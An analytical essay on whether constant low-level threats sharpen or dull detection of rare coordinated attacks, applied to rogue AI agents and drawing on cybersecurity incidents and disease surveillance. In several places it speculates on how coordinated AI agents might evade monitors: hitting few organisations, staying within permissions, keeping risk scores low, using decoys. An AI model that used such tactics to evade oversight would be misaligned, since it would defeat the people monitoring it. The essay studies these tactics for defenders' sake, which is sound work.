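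People could also still tell when an alarm was unusual. Around a few national commemorations, such as Victory Day and Independence Day, the Ukrainian government broadcast nationwide warnings that it had credible intelligence of Russian attacks. When a local siren followed on those days, people responded about 50% more strongly than to similar alerts in the same period, even though the general response was falling. People near the front line also responded more strongly than people farther away in the same alert region, although the threshold for sounding the alert was the same. A separate, rarely used level of alarm might therefore get the attention of officials who had grown used to routine reports of rogue agents, but someone would first have to recognise that the threat deserved it.

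## What endemic cybercrime built, and which intrusions it still missed

The air-raid studies measured individuals, who tire. An organisation can replace tired people, record what they learned and buy better instruments, so constant incidents could dull each analyst a little and still improve the defence as a whole. Cybercrime is the main example used to support this idea. Worms, fraud and extortion have been endemic on computer networks since the 1990s, and defenders now have response teams, information-sharing centres, sensors across the internet and an industry of professional investigators. The example supports the sharpening view only if crime caused this capacity and the capacity also catches rare intrusions by states with strategic aims. Those intrusions are the closest match in computer security to a coordinated AI threat.

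### Response teams and sharing centres

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. It infected an estimated 6,000 machines, around a tenth of the internet then, and reinfected them so often that many became unusable. Researchers at several universities soon worked out how to stop it but had trouble telling other sites, partly because many had disconnected to stay safe. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the CERT Coordination Center, a permanent team to take reports of such incidents and coordinate the response.

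The first response team was set up with defence funding after a single incident, the Morris worm of 1988, rather than in response to endemic cybercrime. Morris apparently meant no harm, and hardly anyone made money from attacking networked computers at the time.

Fear of a rare disaster was also the documented cause of information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which competitors in the same sector could use to tell one another about attacks. In 1996, the year after the Oklahoma City bombing, President Clinton appointed a commission to study how an enemy might cripple the country by attacking its infrastructure. In May 1998, after the commission's work, he signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to create ISACs. The financial sector opened the first in 1999.

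Everyday crime probably did more to keep the centres running. Banks pay fees to belong to the financial centre, and their daily losses to fraud give them a reason to renew. A centre that covered only strategic attacks would have had almost nothing to share for years at a time.

### Honeypots and network telescopes

A honeypot is a computer that defenders leave exposed so that attackers will break into it, which lets researchers capture and analyze the malicious program. Legitimate users have no reason to connect to it, so nearly every connection is hostile or a mistake. This largely avoids Axelsson's base-rate problem, because there is little legitimate activity for a detector to mistake for an attack.

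A network telescope applies the same idea to a whole block of unused internet addresses. The operator records whatever traffic arrives. Some of it comes from worms that try random addresses in search of new victims. Some is "backscatter", which is a flooded website's replies to forged addresses. Attackers often put random sender addresses on the traffic they send, and some of those addresses fall within the telescope. Researchers can use the share of replies that arrives there to estimate the size of a flood they never saw directly.

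A larger telescope detects a worm sooner. If a telescope covers a fraction f of all addresses, and an infected computer tries r random addresses a second, the computer first reaches an address in the telescope after 1 ÷ (f × r) seconds on average. The University of California, San Diego, long ran a telescope that covered about 1/256 of the older kind of internet address. It would detect a computer that tried ten addresses a second in about 26 seconds on average. A telescope of 65,536 addresses would take nearly two hours.

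Old worms keep circulating, and their traffic gives telescope operators a baseline. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, describes a jump above that baseline on 20 November 2008. For most of that day, about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed a telescope run by the research institute SRI International, barely more than the usual noise from older programs. The number began to climb at six in the evening and reached 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning, an increase that took little skill to notice.

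Attackers adapt to such sensors, however. This worm, Conficker, avoided known honeypots and internet domains connected to security researchers in its second version. An intruder who picks a victim by hand also sends nothing to unused addresses, so even an enormous telescope would not record the break-in. A telescope could likewise reveal a population of AI agents that spread by random scanning, but it would not detect agents that logged in with stolen passwords.

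### The Conficker Working Group

The Conficker worm turned infected computers into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that one person or group can command. Each machine generated the same list of 250 domain names a day and tried to reach them for new instructions. Its author could give orders by registering just one of those names, so defenders had to hold or block all 250 every day to cut the author off.

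The people who fought Conficker knew from an earlier case that this could work. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye registered the domains of Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam, and kept its owners locked out for about two weeks until the money ran out. The Conficker group remembered the cost and persuaded ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, to waive its registration fees. Most of the core members already knew one another. One told the Rendon Group that 80% to 90% of the names on the group's list would recur on lists from other efforts against malicious software. This is the best evidence that constant crime prepares defenders for something larger, since their experience and trust in one another came from earlier cases.

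By 12 February 2009 the group had registered every Conficker domain for the next ten days. Conficker's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day under more than 100 top-level domains, many of them national, such as China's .cn. In less than three weeks, the group and ICANN persuaded most of the national registries to cooperate. Each infected machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day, so a single name the group missed would reach about 1% of the machines that day.

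Nobody ever used the botnet for a major attack, and most of the group's members count that as their success. It is hard to tell how much credit they deserve. The botnet's only known use was in April 2009, to install spam software and fake antivirus programs, and the Rendon Group observes that the botnet's author did not seem to have tried very hard. The history also relies on interviews with 15 members, who then reviewed the draft.

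It also openly describes the group's failures. In March 2009 the group missed a few domains through human error, and the worm's author upgraded more machines. The new version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, so blocking domains no longer cut it off. A year after the worm appeared, at least five million computers still carried the older versions, and members called the clean-up an "absolute failure". Nobody had identified the author. The group shared information with the US government but seldom received any back. One member described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", though the government did fund SRI's analysis of the worm.

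Joint action also came long after the first signs. The telescope registered the worm within hours, and Microsoft urged customers to install the relevant patch within two days. By late December, between 1 million and 1.5 million computers were infected, but the group's mailing list began only on 28 January, ten weeks after the outbreak.

The members were mostly volunteers who worked nights and weekends, and several described burnout. The Rendon Group asks what would happen if several threats of this size came at once, given that one had exhausted the people who could fight it. One person suggested that Conficker was a decoy meant to distract from other malicious software such as Zeus and Torpig, which were quietly making criminals rich. That was not the prevailing view, but a coordinated group of AI agents would need few resources to create such a distraction.

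### How long intruders stay hidden

Mandiant, an American firm now owned by Google, investigates computer break-ins and publishes an annual report on them. The first edition, *M-Trends* (2010), drew on investigations for the US government, defence contractors and other companies. It described the "advanced persistent threat", Mandiant's name for a set of intruders who spied on such victims for years. SANS's *M-Trends the advanced persistent threat* quotes Mandiant's finding that ordinary antivirus and similar programs detected only 24% of the intruders' malware that Mandiant examined.

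Later editions report the median "dwell time", the number of days an attacker is present before anyone detects the intrusion. This is close to detection delay. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) gives the medians from 2011 to 2024, and the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) adds 2025.

| Year of investigation | Median days undetected | Share of victims who found the intrusion themselves |
|---|---|---|
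| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

The fall in intruders' stays from more than a year to two weeks is weaker evidence for the sharpening view than it first appears, because the sample consists of one firm's clients and its make-up has changed. CIO's *Firms detect breaches sooner, but attackers have gotten nastier* quotes Charles Carmakal of Mandiant as saying that a company that detects a breach and shuts it down within days would not appear in the figures. Leaving out those companies makes defenders look slower than they are. The figures also exclude intrusions that nobody has found, including the best-hidden ones, which makes defenders look better than they are.

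Ransomware distorts the median further. Gangs that encrypt a victim's files have to announce themselves to get paid, so their victims learn of the intrusion quickly even if detection hasn't improved. Verdict attributes part of the median's fall between 2011 and 2020 to this. In 2024, 49% of the ransomware victims in Mandiant's cases learned of the intrusion from the attacker, after a median of five days. Those who discovered it themselves took 29 days.

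Ransomware can't account for the whole decline. It figured in only 21% of the 2024 investigations, and about 60% of the other intrusions were discovered within 30 days. Sophos (2025), another security firm, reports a similar median of 11.5 days for its cases without ransomware. Mandiant's median for intrusions that victims found themselves, which excludes those revealed by a ransom note, fell from 56 days in 2015 to 10 in 2024. Some of that drop may reflect criminals who move faster and set off more alarms in their first week, but better monitoring probably explains part of it.

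Espionage cases improved much less. The median time to detect them in 2025 was 122 days, and cases that involved BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that gives intruders a way back in, averaged 393 days, close to the median for all cases in 2011. Spies increasingly hide in routers and other devices at the edge of a network that cannot run ordinary detection software. Many organisations also delete their logs after 90 days, so more than half of the espionage victims with such a policy would have no record of the day the intruders arrived by the time they detected them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes this as leaving victims blind to how the break-in happened.

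### Monitoring built for common attacks

Mandiant's *M-Trends* report on the cases of 2011 offers an explanation. Companies had spent millions on antivirus software and network monitoring that frequently detected little more than common worms, botnets and infected websites, and the report argued that this gave them "a false sense of preparedness". In every case Mandiant investigated, the attackers had used valid passwords or other genuine credentials, and only 54% of the compromised machines contained malicious software. At one technology company, the intruders had reached 63 machines and left malicious software on 12. Mandiant had an interest in this conclusion because it sells investigations that find compromised machines without malicious software, but the success of intruders with valid credentials in later years supports it.

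The same report warned that cleaning up a familiar program could hide a larger incident. A technician who finds a widely available hacking tool may delete it and move on, even though spies use the same tools as thieves. Radiologists make much the same mistake when they find one abnormality and stop looking for others.

Mandiant advises security teams to treat minor alerts as critical. The advice has become more urgent because criminals now specialise. One group breaks in, for example with a fake browser update, and another takes over to do the serious damage. According to Mandiant, the median time between the first break-in and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But if every minor alert is critical, analysts can't tell which to read first, and they already leave many unread. Mandiant also suggests looking for connections between alerts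 instead of judging each alone. This deals better with the base-rate problem and is closer to what analysts would have to do to find AI agents that work together.

### SolarWinds

Intruders had been inside SolarWinds, a Texas software company, since 2019. They hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, its program for managing computer networks. The updates went out from March 2020, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The intruders then explored the networks of victims that included nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the US government, which blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The campaign was not exposed until December 2020.

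FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time, found them after they broke into its network. Its security staff noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account to receive login codes. They asked the employee, who said the phone wasn't his. Investigators then traced the intrusion to the company's Orion server, took the software apart and found the backdoor. FireEye published what it knew, so thousands of other organisations could check their own systems.

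A supporter of the sharpening view can point out that an unfamiliar phone is a very minor alert. FireEye's staff followed it up because they dealt with break-ins every day, and they had the skill to trace the intrusion from the phone to a line of code in another company's product. FireEye could employ them because constant intrusions had created demand for their work. An opponent can reply that thousands of organisations had the same backdoor for months, despite all the monitoring developed in response to three decades of worms and fraud, and that the government's own intrusion-detection system also missed it.

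Earlier clues had also led nowhere. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the US Justice Department noticed in May 2020 odd traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion. The department called in Mandiant and contacted SolarWinds, whose engineers could not find a flaw in their code. The department's staff had detected the intrusion and examined the signs, but nobody recognised that what looked like a problem with one server was part of a campaign.

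The number of victims may have mattered as much as anyone's skill. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation the spies explored had a 1% chance of tracing the intrusion to its source, independently of the others. With 100 organisations, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, but with ten it is under 10%. Victims that are each poor at detecting intrusions can therefore still expose a very broad campaign, as long as whichever one finds it tells the others. A coordinated AI threat would largely avoid this risk if it kept to a few organisations.

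### Volt Typhoon and NotPetya

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water systems. Microsoft and US agencies exposed it in May 2023. In February 2024 the agencies reported that it had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years (about 20 times the period a 90-day log covers). They judged that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis.

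The group used hardly any malicious software. It logged in with stolen credentials and used the built-in Windows tools that administrators use every day, a technique known as living off the land. It also sent its traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices, so the connections seemed to come from ordinary American addresses. Antivirus software had almost no suspicious files to find, and systems that looked for unusual activity had little to flag, because a real administrator might have typed the same commands.

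Common attackers also make more serious ones harder to identify. In April 2024 Palo Alto Networks disclosed a flaw in its firewall software that a single group had been exploiting in secret. Within two weeks, Mandiant observed more than a dozen groups using it, including an extortion gang. From then on, a defender who saw someone exploiting the flaw could infer very little about who it was or how much it mattered.

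The NotPetya attackers disguised sabotage as crime. On 27 June 2017 their program spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, encrypted their computers and demanded $300 in bitcoin from each victim. It resembled known ransomware called Petya, and the WannaCry ransomware had spread worldwide only six weeks earlier. Within days researchers established that victims could not recover their files even if they paid. Mandiant attributes the attack to a unit of Russian military intelligence, which timed it for Ukraine's Constitution Day. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

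Experience with ransomware helped the researchers see through NotPetya's disguise quickly, but their diagnosis still took days and the program could cross a corporate network in minutes, so any useful warning had to come earlier. The attackers spread NotPetya through updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and the security firm ESET later found that they had been tampering with those updates since April. ESET also traced a smaller ransomware outbreak in May to M.E.Doc, but at the time it was just one of many ransomware cases that year.

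On the four steps, the cases compare as follows.

| Case | Sensed | Read | Recognised | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Within hours | Within days | Yes, as a large botnet | After ten weeks; orders mostly blocked, machines not cleaned |
| SolarWinds | By a few victims | By those few | After about nine months | Too late to prevent the spying |
| Volt Typhoon | Hardly, for five years in some networks | Seldom | By 2023 | Before any known sabotage |
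| NotPetya | Only once the damage began, by most victims | Yes | As sabotage, within days | Too late |

Defenders sensed Conficker best, the case most like everyday crime. In the three state operations, the trouble began at sensing or recognition, before anyone could act. Volt Typhoon shows that a very late discovery can still be useful if the attacker is waiting for a crisis, although the agencies may not have found every network it entered.

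### Whether crime built the defences

A defence agency created the first response team after a shock, and a presidential directive led to the sharing centres. Private firms and volunteers led the fight against Conficker, with little government help. Mandiant, whose staff helped to uncover SolarWinds, is also a private firm, but its first M-Trends report was about spies, and its clients included government agencies and defence contractors. Its investigators already had experience with the kind of intruder they later caught. SolarWinds is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that experience with common crime carries over to rare strategic attacks.

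Cybercrime's clearest contribution was to keep defenders employed and in touch with one another. Of the groups Mandiant observed in 2024, 55% were financially motivated and 8% were espionage groups, and a firm that handled only espionage would be much smaller. The people who fought the Conficker worm knew whom to call because they had fought spam together. No one can say how much of this governments would have paid for without cybercrime, because crime, espionage and the internet all grew over the same years.

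If AI follows this pattern, one frightening incident and a public budget could establish the institutions, and endemic rogue activity would help maintain them. But that maintenance would be biased, because companies buy protection against the losses they actually suffer. This is why the monitoring of 2011 was good at finding worms and poor at noticing an intruder with a valid password. Cloud providers that lose money to fraudulent agents would have good reason to pay for sensors that detect them. Someone else, most likely a government, would have to pay to search for agents that cause no losses until they act together.

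## Security alerts that were seen and not believed

Buying sensors completes only the first of the four steps, because somebody still has to read what they produce. Many companies give this job to a security operations centre, a team that monitors networks and responds to attacks. Some run their own, and others hire an outside firm that watches many customers at once. These teams already deal with a constant stream of minor attacks, so they are a close equivalent to analysts in a world with endemic rogue AI activity. In some of their worst failures, somebody saw the decisive alert early but nobody acted on it.

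### How an alert reaches a person

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes the route a security alert takes. A sensor, such as antivirus software on a laptop or an intrusion detection system that inspects network traffic, sends an alert when something matches one of its rules. A central program collects alerts and logs from across the company, combines those that seem related and ranks the results. An analyst takes one from the queue and decides whether it is real, often using a playbook that lists the checks to make. If it looks real, the analyst escalates it to a more senior colleague or an incident responder. When an outside firm does the monitoring, it often has no authority to shut anything down, so it notifies the customer, who decides what to do.

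In an interview, one analyst described a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, and attackers try to slip such commands into websites. Every sale set off an alert for an attack. The analyst could not switch off the rule behind these alerts, because it would also catch a real attack.

When there are too many alerts, a real one can be lost anywhere along this route. Rules loose enough to catch new malware fire so often that nobody has time to review the results. Low-priority alerts can wait in the queue until they no longer matter. Analysts whose managers count closed tickets have a reason to hurry. Analysts at outside firms often fear missing something, so they pass doubtful alerts to the customer, whose staff then have to sort through them.

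### What the 99% consists of

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners online and interviewed 21 people in seven security operations centres, most of them in the UK. They recruited through contacts in senior management, so the sample is not random. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently report security events that did not happen, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of false positives at one centre.

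In most of that 99%, the software had worked correctly. The analysts distinguished a "false alarm", an alert with no security event behind it, from a "benign trigger", where the rule correctly finds what it was written to find but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, many companies knowingly run outdated versions of Java, and a sensor that reports vulnerable versions is right every time.

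A more accurate detector would not reduce benign triggers. A system that flagged AI agents for exchanging instructions could correctly flag ten thousand exchanges a month that the agents' owners wanted. Analysts need context to settle such cases, and they often lack it. One team spent time on a surge of strange traffic that the network staff at the next desk could not explain. The traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had mentioned to the analysts.

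*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million alerts that one security operations centre logged between 2018 and 2022. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), which summarises the results, the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 49% were benign triggers, 27% were failed attack attempts and 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. At those volumes, 0.01% is between two and thirteen alerts a day.

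These figures count the alerts that arrive, so the queue left after filtering is a better guide to how many go unread. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a centre that received thousands of raw alerts a day in December 2025. After software had filtered them and removed duplicates, hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still needed a person, and analysts spent 10 to 20 minutes on each. At 300 alerts a day, that would be 50 to 100 hours of daily work, enough for roughly six to thirteen full-time analysts. A smaller team would have to rush or leave some alerts unread.

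More than half the alerts that *SherAgent* examined had also never occurred before, so analysts had no earlier case to compare them with. Years of incidents may therefore provide less of a baseline than the sharpening view implies, at least for individual alerts.

Many organisations receive far fewer alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median at roughly 100 a day and the largest environments at nearly 1,000, although it cites other reports of well over 10,000 and notes that no standard benchmark exists.

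### Target, 2013

The American retailer Target installed a $1.6 million malware-detection system from FireEye a few months before thieves broke into its network. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the theft from press reports and expert analyses.

The thieves entered Target's network on 12 November 2013, reportedly with login details they had stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They tested a program that copied card details from the shops' payment terminals, and by 30 November they had installed it on most of the terminals. That day they also installed a second program on one of Target's servers to send the stolen data out of the company, and they updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. FireEye's system raised an urgent alert at each installation, and Target's Symantec antivirus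 software had already detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November.

According to Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts in Bangalore noticed the FireEye alert and escalated it to Target's security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. FireEye's system could have deleted the program automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function. Alahmadi and colleagues say security teams commonly disable such functions because they have seen too many false positives to trust a tool with decisions that could interrupt the business.

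The thieves began moving data out on 2 December, two days after the first FireEye alert, and took 11 gigabytes over two weeks. The FireEye system had also identified the servers where the stolen data was held for days at a time. Target's executives learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December. The thieves had taken details of about 40 million cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

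Target's sensors therefore detected the theft in time to prevent it, and at least one team read the alert. It is unclear whether the staff in Minneapolis missed the danger or recognised it and didn't act. The Senate staff suggest that people may have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently. The alert's generic name, "malware.binary", would have made the danger harder to recognise. But the false-positive explanation is conjecture, so Target is weaker evidence of alert fatigue than its fame suggests. The strength of a warning can't fully explain whether people act on it either, since FireEye's own staff later uncovered the SolarWinds campaign from a much weaker sign.

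### 3CX, 2023

In the 3CX case, people said they had read the alerts and not believed them. 3CX makes telephone software for businesses and had more than 600,000 customers, according to Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious*. Attackers planted malicious code in its desktop app, which customers then installed as an ordinary update. Proteus Cyber's *Hackers compromise 3CX desktop app in a supply chain attack* reports that one infected copy carried a genuine 3CX digital signature from 3 March 2023.

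On 22 March the security firm SentinelOne saw a spike in detections of the behaviour of 3CX's app, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* (2023). The same day a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone else was getting the alerts, and others said they were. One user blamed the alerts on a glitch in SentinelOne's product and created exceptions so that the app could run, according to Kowatek's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious*, a reworded copy of the Ars Technica report. 3CX's support staff also called the alerts a potential false positive.

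3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later denied that the company had ignored the alerts, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). He said 3CX had checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products, and received the all clear. It checked again a few days later with the same result. 3CX understood what had happened only when the security firm CrowdStrike supplied full details, a week after the first forum posts.

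Galea said that false positives were not unusual for apps of this kind, and he looked for a second sign before he accepted the first. That is sensible when real attacks are rare, but he chose a poor test. SentinelOne's software had reacted to what the app did, whereas a VirusTotal scan relies heavily on resemblance to malware that somebody has already identified. New malicious code may well pass such a scan, so the clean result was weak evidence that the app was safe. Anyone who checked a suspected AI campaign only against known campaigns could be wrongly reassured in the same way.

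The forum brought together reports from separate customers, as someone who holds the sharpening view would recommend, but the reports did not show whether the app was compromised. If many companies report the same alert at once, either the app is compromised or the detector is faulty, and 3CX's customers were used to faulty detectors. Someone had to analyze the app to find out which was true.

### The vulnerability database and curl

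Defenders can also lose a warning before anyone decides whether to believe it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws. Its analysts add severity scores, affected products and other details that help defenders decide what to fix first. This work, which NIST calls enrichment, is a form of triage for everyone who uses the list.

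Since early 2024, NIST has struggled to keep up with the software flaws submitted to its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference on 15 April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* reports.

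That day NIST announced that it would continue to list every flaw but enrich only those that met its priority criteria, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. It stopped trying to clear the backlog and moved unprocessed entries from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, from which it would pick out any that met the criteria. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that NIST admitted the new rules might miss some flaws with a serious impact.

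This was a sensible way to ration attention. But people who write priority rules in advance have to base them largely on dangers already understood. Under similar rules for rogue AI incidents, the first odd sign of a coordinated campaign could never be scheduled for review.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used free program for transferring data, had a different problem. In April 2019 it began paying people who found security flaws in the program, and it later received many worthless reports written with AI. These were easy to produce but took a long time to disprove. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, ended the payments at the end of January 2026. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes his complaint that the submissions took "a serious mental toll".

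He had already tried other remedies, according to LWN, a news site for Linux and free software. A form that asked reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. Reporters also labelled everything critical, hoping for a reward, which made the label useless for triage.

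The curl project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, blames the bounty for encouraging people to make up problems. Ending the bounty reduced the incentive to send junk, but it also removed a reason for skilled people to look for real flaws. Rejecting every report written with AI would have been a mistake. Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

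### Whether filters and AI can keep up

Security teams can cut much of this volume with risk-based alerting. Each suspicious event adds points to the score of the user or machine involved, and analysts receive an alert only when the score passes a threshold. Suppose this reduced 100 alerts, seven of them genuine, to 20, six of them genuine. Analysts would have a fifth as many alerts to read and would miss one genuine alert. But a campaign that spread its activity across thousands of accounts might keep each account's score below the threshold.

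Teams can also tune the detection rules by adding exceptions for activity they have found to be harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that these exceptions accumulate and tend to stay in place. Each may be justified when an analyst writes it, but an attacker whose behaviour fits an old exception will raise no alert. This tuning makes alerts easier to read but somewhat weakens sensing.

AI might let a team read more without such exceptions. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this with 167 professional analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the AI agent in the trial. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI and received the emails in random order. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and received the emails it had classified as malicious first. A third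 group received the emails in the same order as the second but did not know that an AI had chosen it.

In Microsoft's product, the agent closes emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono calculated the main results as if the trial had worked that way. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and about 83% of that gain came from the shorter queue rather than the agent's advice. They caught 88% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts without AI, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

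The improvement in detection depended on a faultless agent. The original collection contained only 11 malicious emails, and the agent had judged all of them correctly. Bono therefore added wrong verdicts to mimic an agent that caught 80% of malicious emails. Analysts with this agent caught 70%, which was not significantly different from the 79% they caught without AI. The agent passed on 80% of the malicious emails, and the analysts recognised 88% of those. At that recognition rate, the agent would have to pass on about 90% of malicious emails before the combination caught more than analysts alone.

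Human review was a poor safeguard against the agent's errors. Analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts who had no AI. Analysts with the agent were willing to question it when it labeled an email malicious, but were much more likely to accept its verdict when it labeled one safe. Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared has little benefit. One possible remedy is for people who cannot see the agent's verdict to review some of those emails.

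Another recent result is promising but less well controlled. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an AI agent detected 97.1% of real incidents in its tests, while analysts reportedly catch 85% to 90%. The analysts' figure comes from general operational data, not from the same cases.

Widespread use of the same triage software could also make a campaign with many victims harder to notice. If the software failed on the same attacks everywhere, a hundred organisations would be little more likely to notice the campaign than one.

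### Habituation and understaffing

More money would fix only some of these failures. NIST's backlog exists almost entirely because it has too much work for its staff, and more analysts or faster tools would reduce it. 3CX had time to check its app twice, and a larger team might well have run the same scan. At Target, extra staff might have investigated the alert or dismissed it sooner. A budget could cover the lost time Stenberg complained about, but new maintainers would soon feel the strain he also described.

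Habituation is hard to distinguish from a reasonable judgment that an alert is probably false. 3CX discounted an alert because similar alerts had usually been wrong, which doesn't require fatigue. Some of the analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed had lost respect for alerts that came without a reason, which may reflect poor tools more than fatigue. An experiment could vary the share of false alerts while keeping workload and time the same for everyone. *Cry Wolf* (2020) provides a platform for such experiments because few existed for security analysts. It cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common, which is consistent with the laboratory searches for rare targets.

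Alahmadi and colleagues recommend that alerts come with an explanation and with context about the network and the business. That should help, but the customer who first raised the 3CX alert had posted some of SentinelOne's reasons on the forum, and people still dismissed the alert. A team that monitors rogue AI agents could also bar analysts from closing an unexplained alert based on a test that a new kind of attack would pass. Following this rule would take analysts time, so the team would need enough people to do it.

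## Endemic disease and the detection of new outbreaks

Doctors have faced the security analysts' problem for much longer. In much of Africa, they see patients with fever every day and can usually attribute it to malaria, typhoid or another familiar disease. The first few patients in an epidemic of a rare virus look much the same. Funding to fight endemic disease has paid for some of the laboratories that might detect such a virus, but doctors also have a reason not to look for one when a familiar disease plausibly explains the fever.

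### How influenza surveillance works

Influenza comes back every year, so health authorities can sample it continuously. In the United States, some clinics swab patients who have a fever and a cough and send the swabs to a laboratory. Technicians first test for influenza A, the group of viruses responsible for every known flu pandemic. If they find it, they test for the subtypes they expect, such as H1N1 and H3N2. A sample that contains influenza A but matches none of these subtypes is called "unsubtypable". State laboratories forward such samples to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose virologists can study the virus's genes.

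The broad test identifies the sample as influenza, and the narrow tests then identify nearly all the ordinary cases. Few samples remain, so CDC can examine each one. CDC used to receive about one report of human infection with swine influenza every year or two. Between December 2005 and January 2009, it received 12. CDC thought better testing in public health laboratories might explain part of the increase. Since 2007, health authorities have also had to report such infections nationally.

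### Two children in California

CDC's *Swine Influenza A (H1N1) Infection in Two Children* (2009) describes the case of a 10-year-old boy in San Diego County who fell ill with a fever, a cough and vomiting on 30 March 2009. A clinic swabbed him for a study of an experimental diagnostic device, which detected influenza A but none of the three subtypes it could recognise. Reference laboratories could not subtype the virus either. CDC received samples on 14 April and determined that the boy had a swine version of H1N1.

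A nine-year-old girl in neighbouring Imperial County had fallen ill two days before him. Her clinic belonged to an influenza surveillance project, and the Naval Health Research Center in San Diego forwarded her sample to CDC as unsubtypable. CDC identified her virus on 17 April, the day the sample arrived. The two viruses were closely related and shared a combination of genes never before reported in pigs or people. Both children had recovered by the time CDC published its report on 21 April, but the new strain went on to cause the 2009 pandemic.

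CDC's records of earlier cases helped it see why the two children's cases mattered. Of the 12 people infected since late 2005, 11 had touched pigs or been near them. Neither child had any known contact with pigs, so the virus might be passing between people. A system that only counted flu patients would have missed the new strain, because influenza activity was falling in both counties.

Luck also played a part, since the boy's swab depended on a device trial that happened to be running at his clinic. His mother and brother had respiratory symptoms around the same time, as did the girl's brother and cousin, but nobody swabbed any of the four while they were ill. Without the trial, CDC would still have found the girl's virus three days later. The boy's case probably mattered more for recognizing the outbreak, because the girl's case alone might have looked like another swine flu infection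 caught from an animal. She had visited an agricultural fair with pigs about four weeks before she fell ill, although she said she had not seen them.

The system therefore contributed more to the identification than luck did, but the virus had already been spreading in Mexico and it was too late to contain it. Any system that relies on samples has this limit. If clinics swab one patient in 1,000, a new strain will infect about 1,000 people on average before a swab detects it. Swabbing twice as many patients would halve that number, but in a growing epidemic this means detecting the strain only one doubling time earlier.

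This success also depended on the new virus being a kind of influenza. If the children had caught an unrelated virus, the broad test would have been negative and the samples would probably have received no further testing. Similarly, a broad search for rogue agents could find the members of a coordinated AI campaign if they broke their operators' limits as ordinary rogue agents do, but it would miss agents that stayed within their permissions until they acted together.

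### Guinea, 2013 and 2014

The West African Ebola epidemic began with a small boy in Meliandou, a village in south-eastern Guinea. He probably fell ill on 26 December 2013, according to *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats*, but nobody identified the disease as Ebola until 21 March 2014.

*Understanding Ebola* describes the first alerts. On 24 January, the head of Meliandou's health post told district officials about five quickly fatal cases of severe diarrhoea. Local health officials investigated and concluded that the symptoms matched cholera, which is endemic there. Bacteria in patients' samples later seemed to confirm this. On 1 February, an infected member of the boy's extended family reached the capital, Conakry. He started several chains of infection there and died four days after arriving. Guinea's health ministry issued its first alert about an unidentified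 disease on 13 March. The World Health Organization (WHO) opened an investigation the same day and suspected Lassa fever, a haemorrhagic disease that is also endemic in the region.

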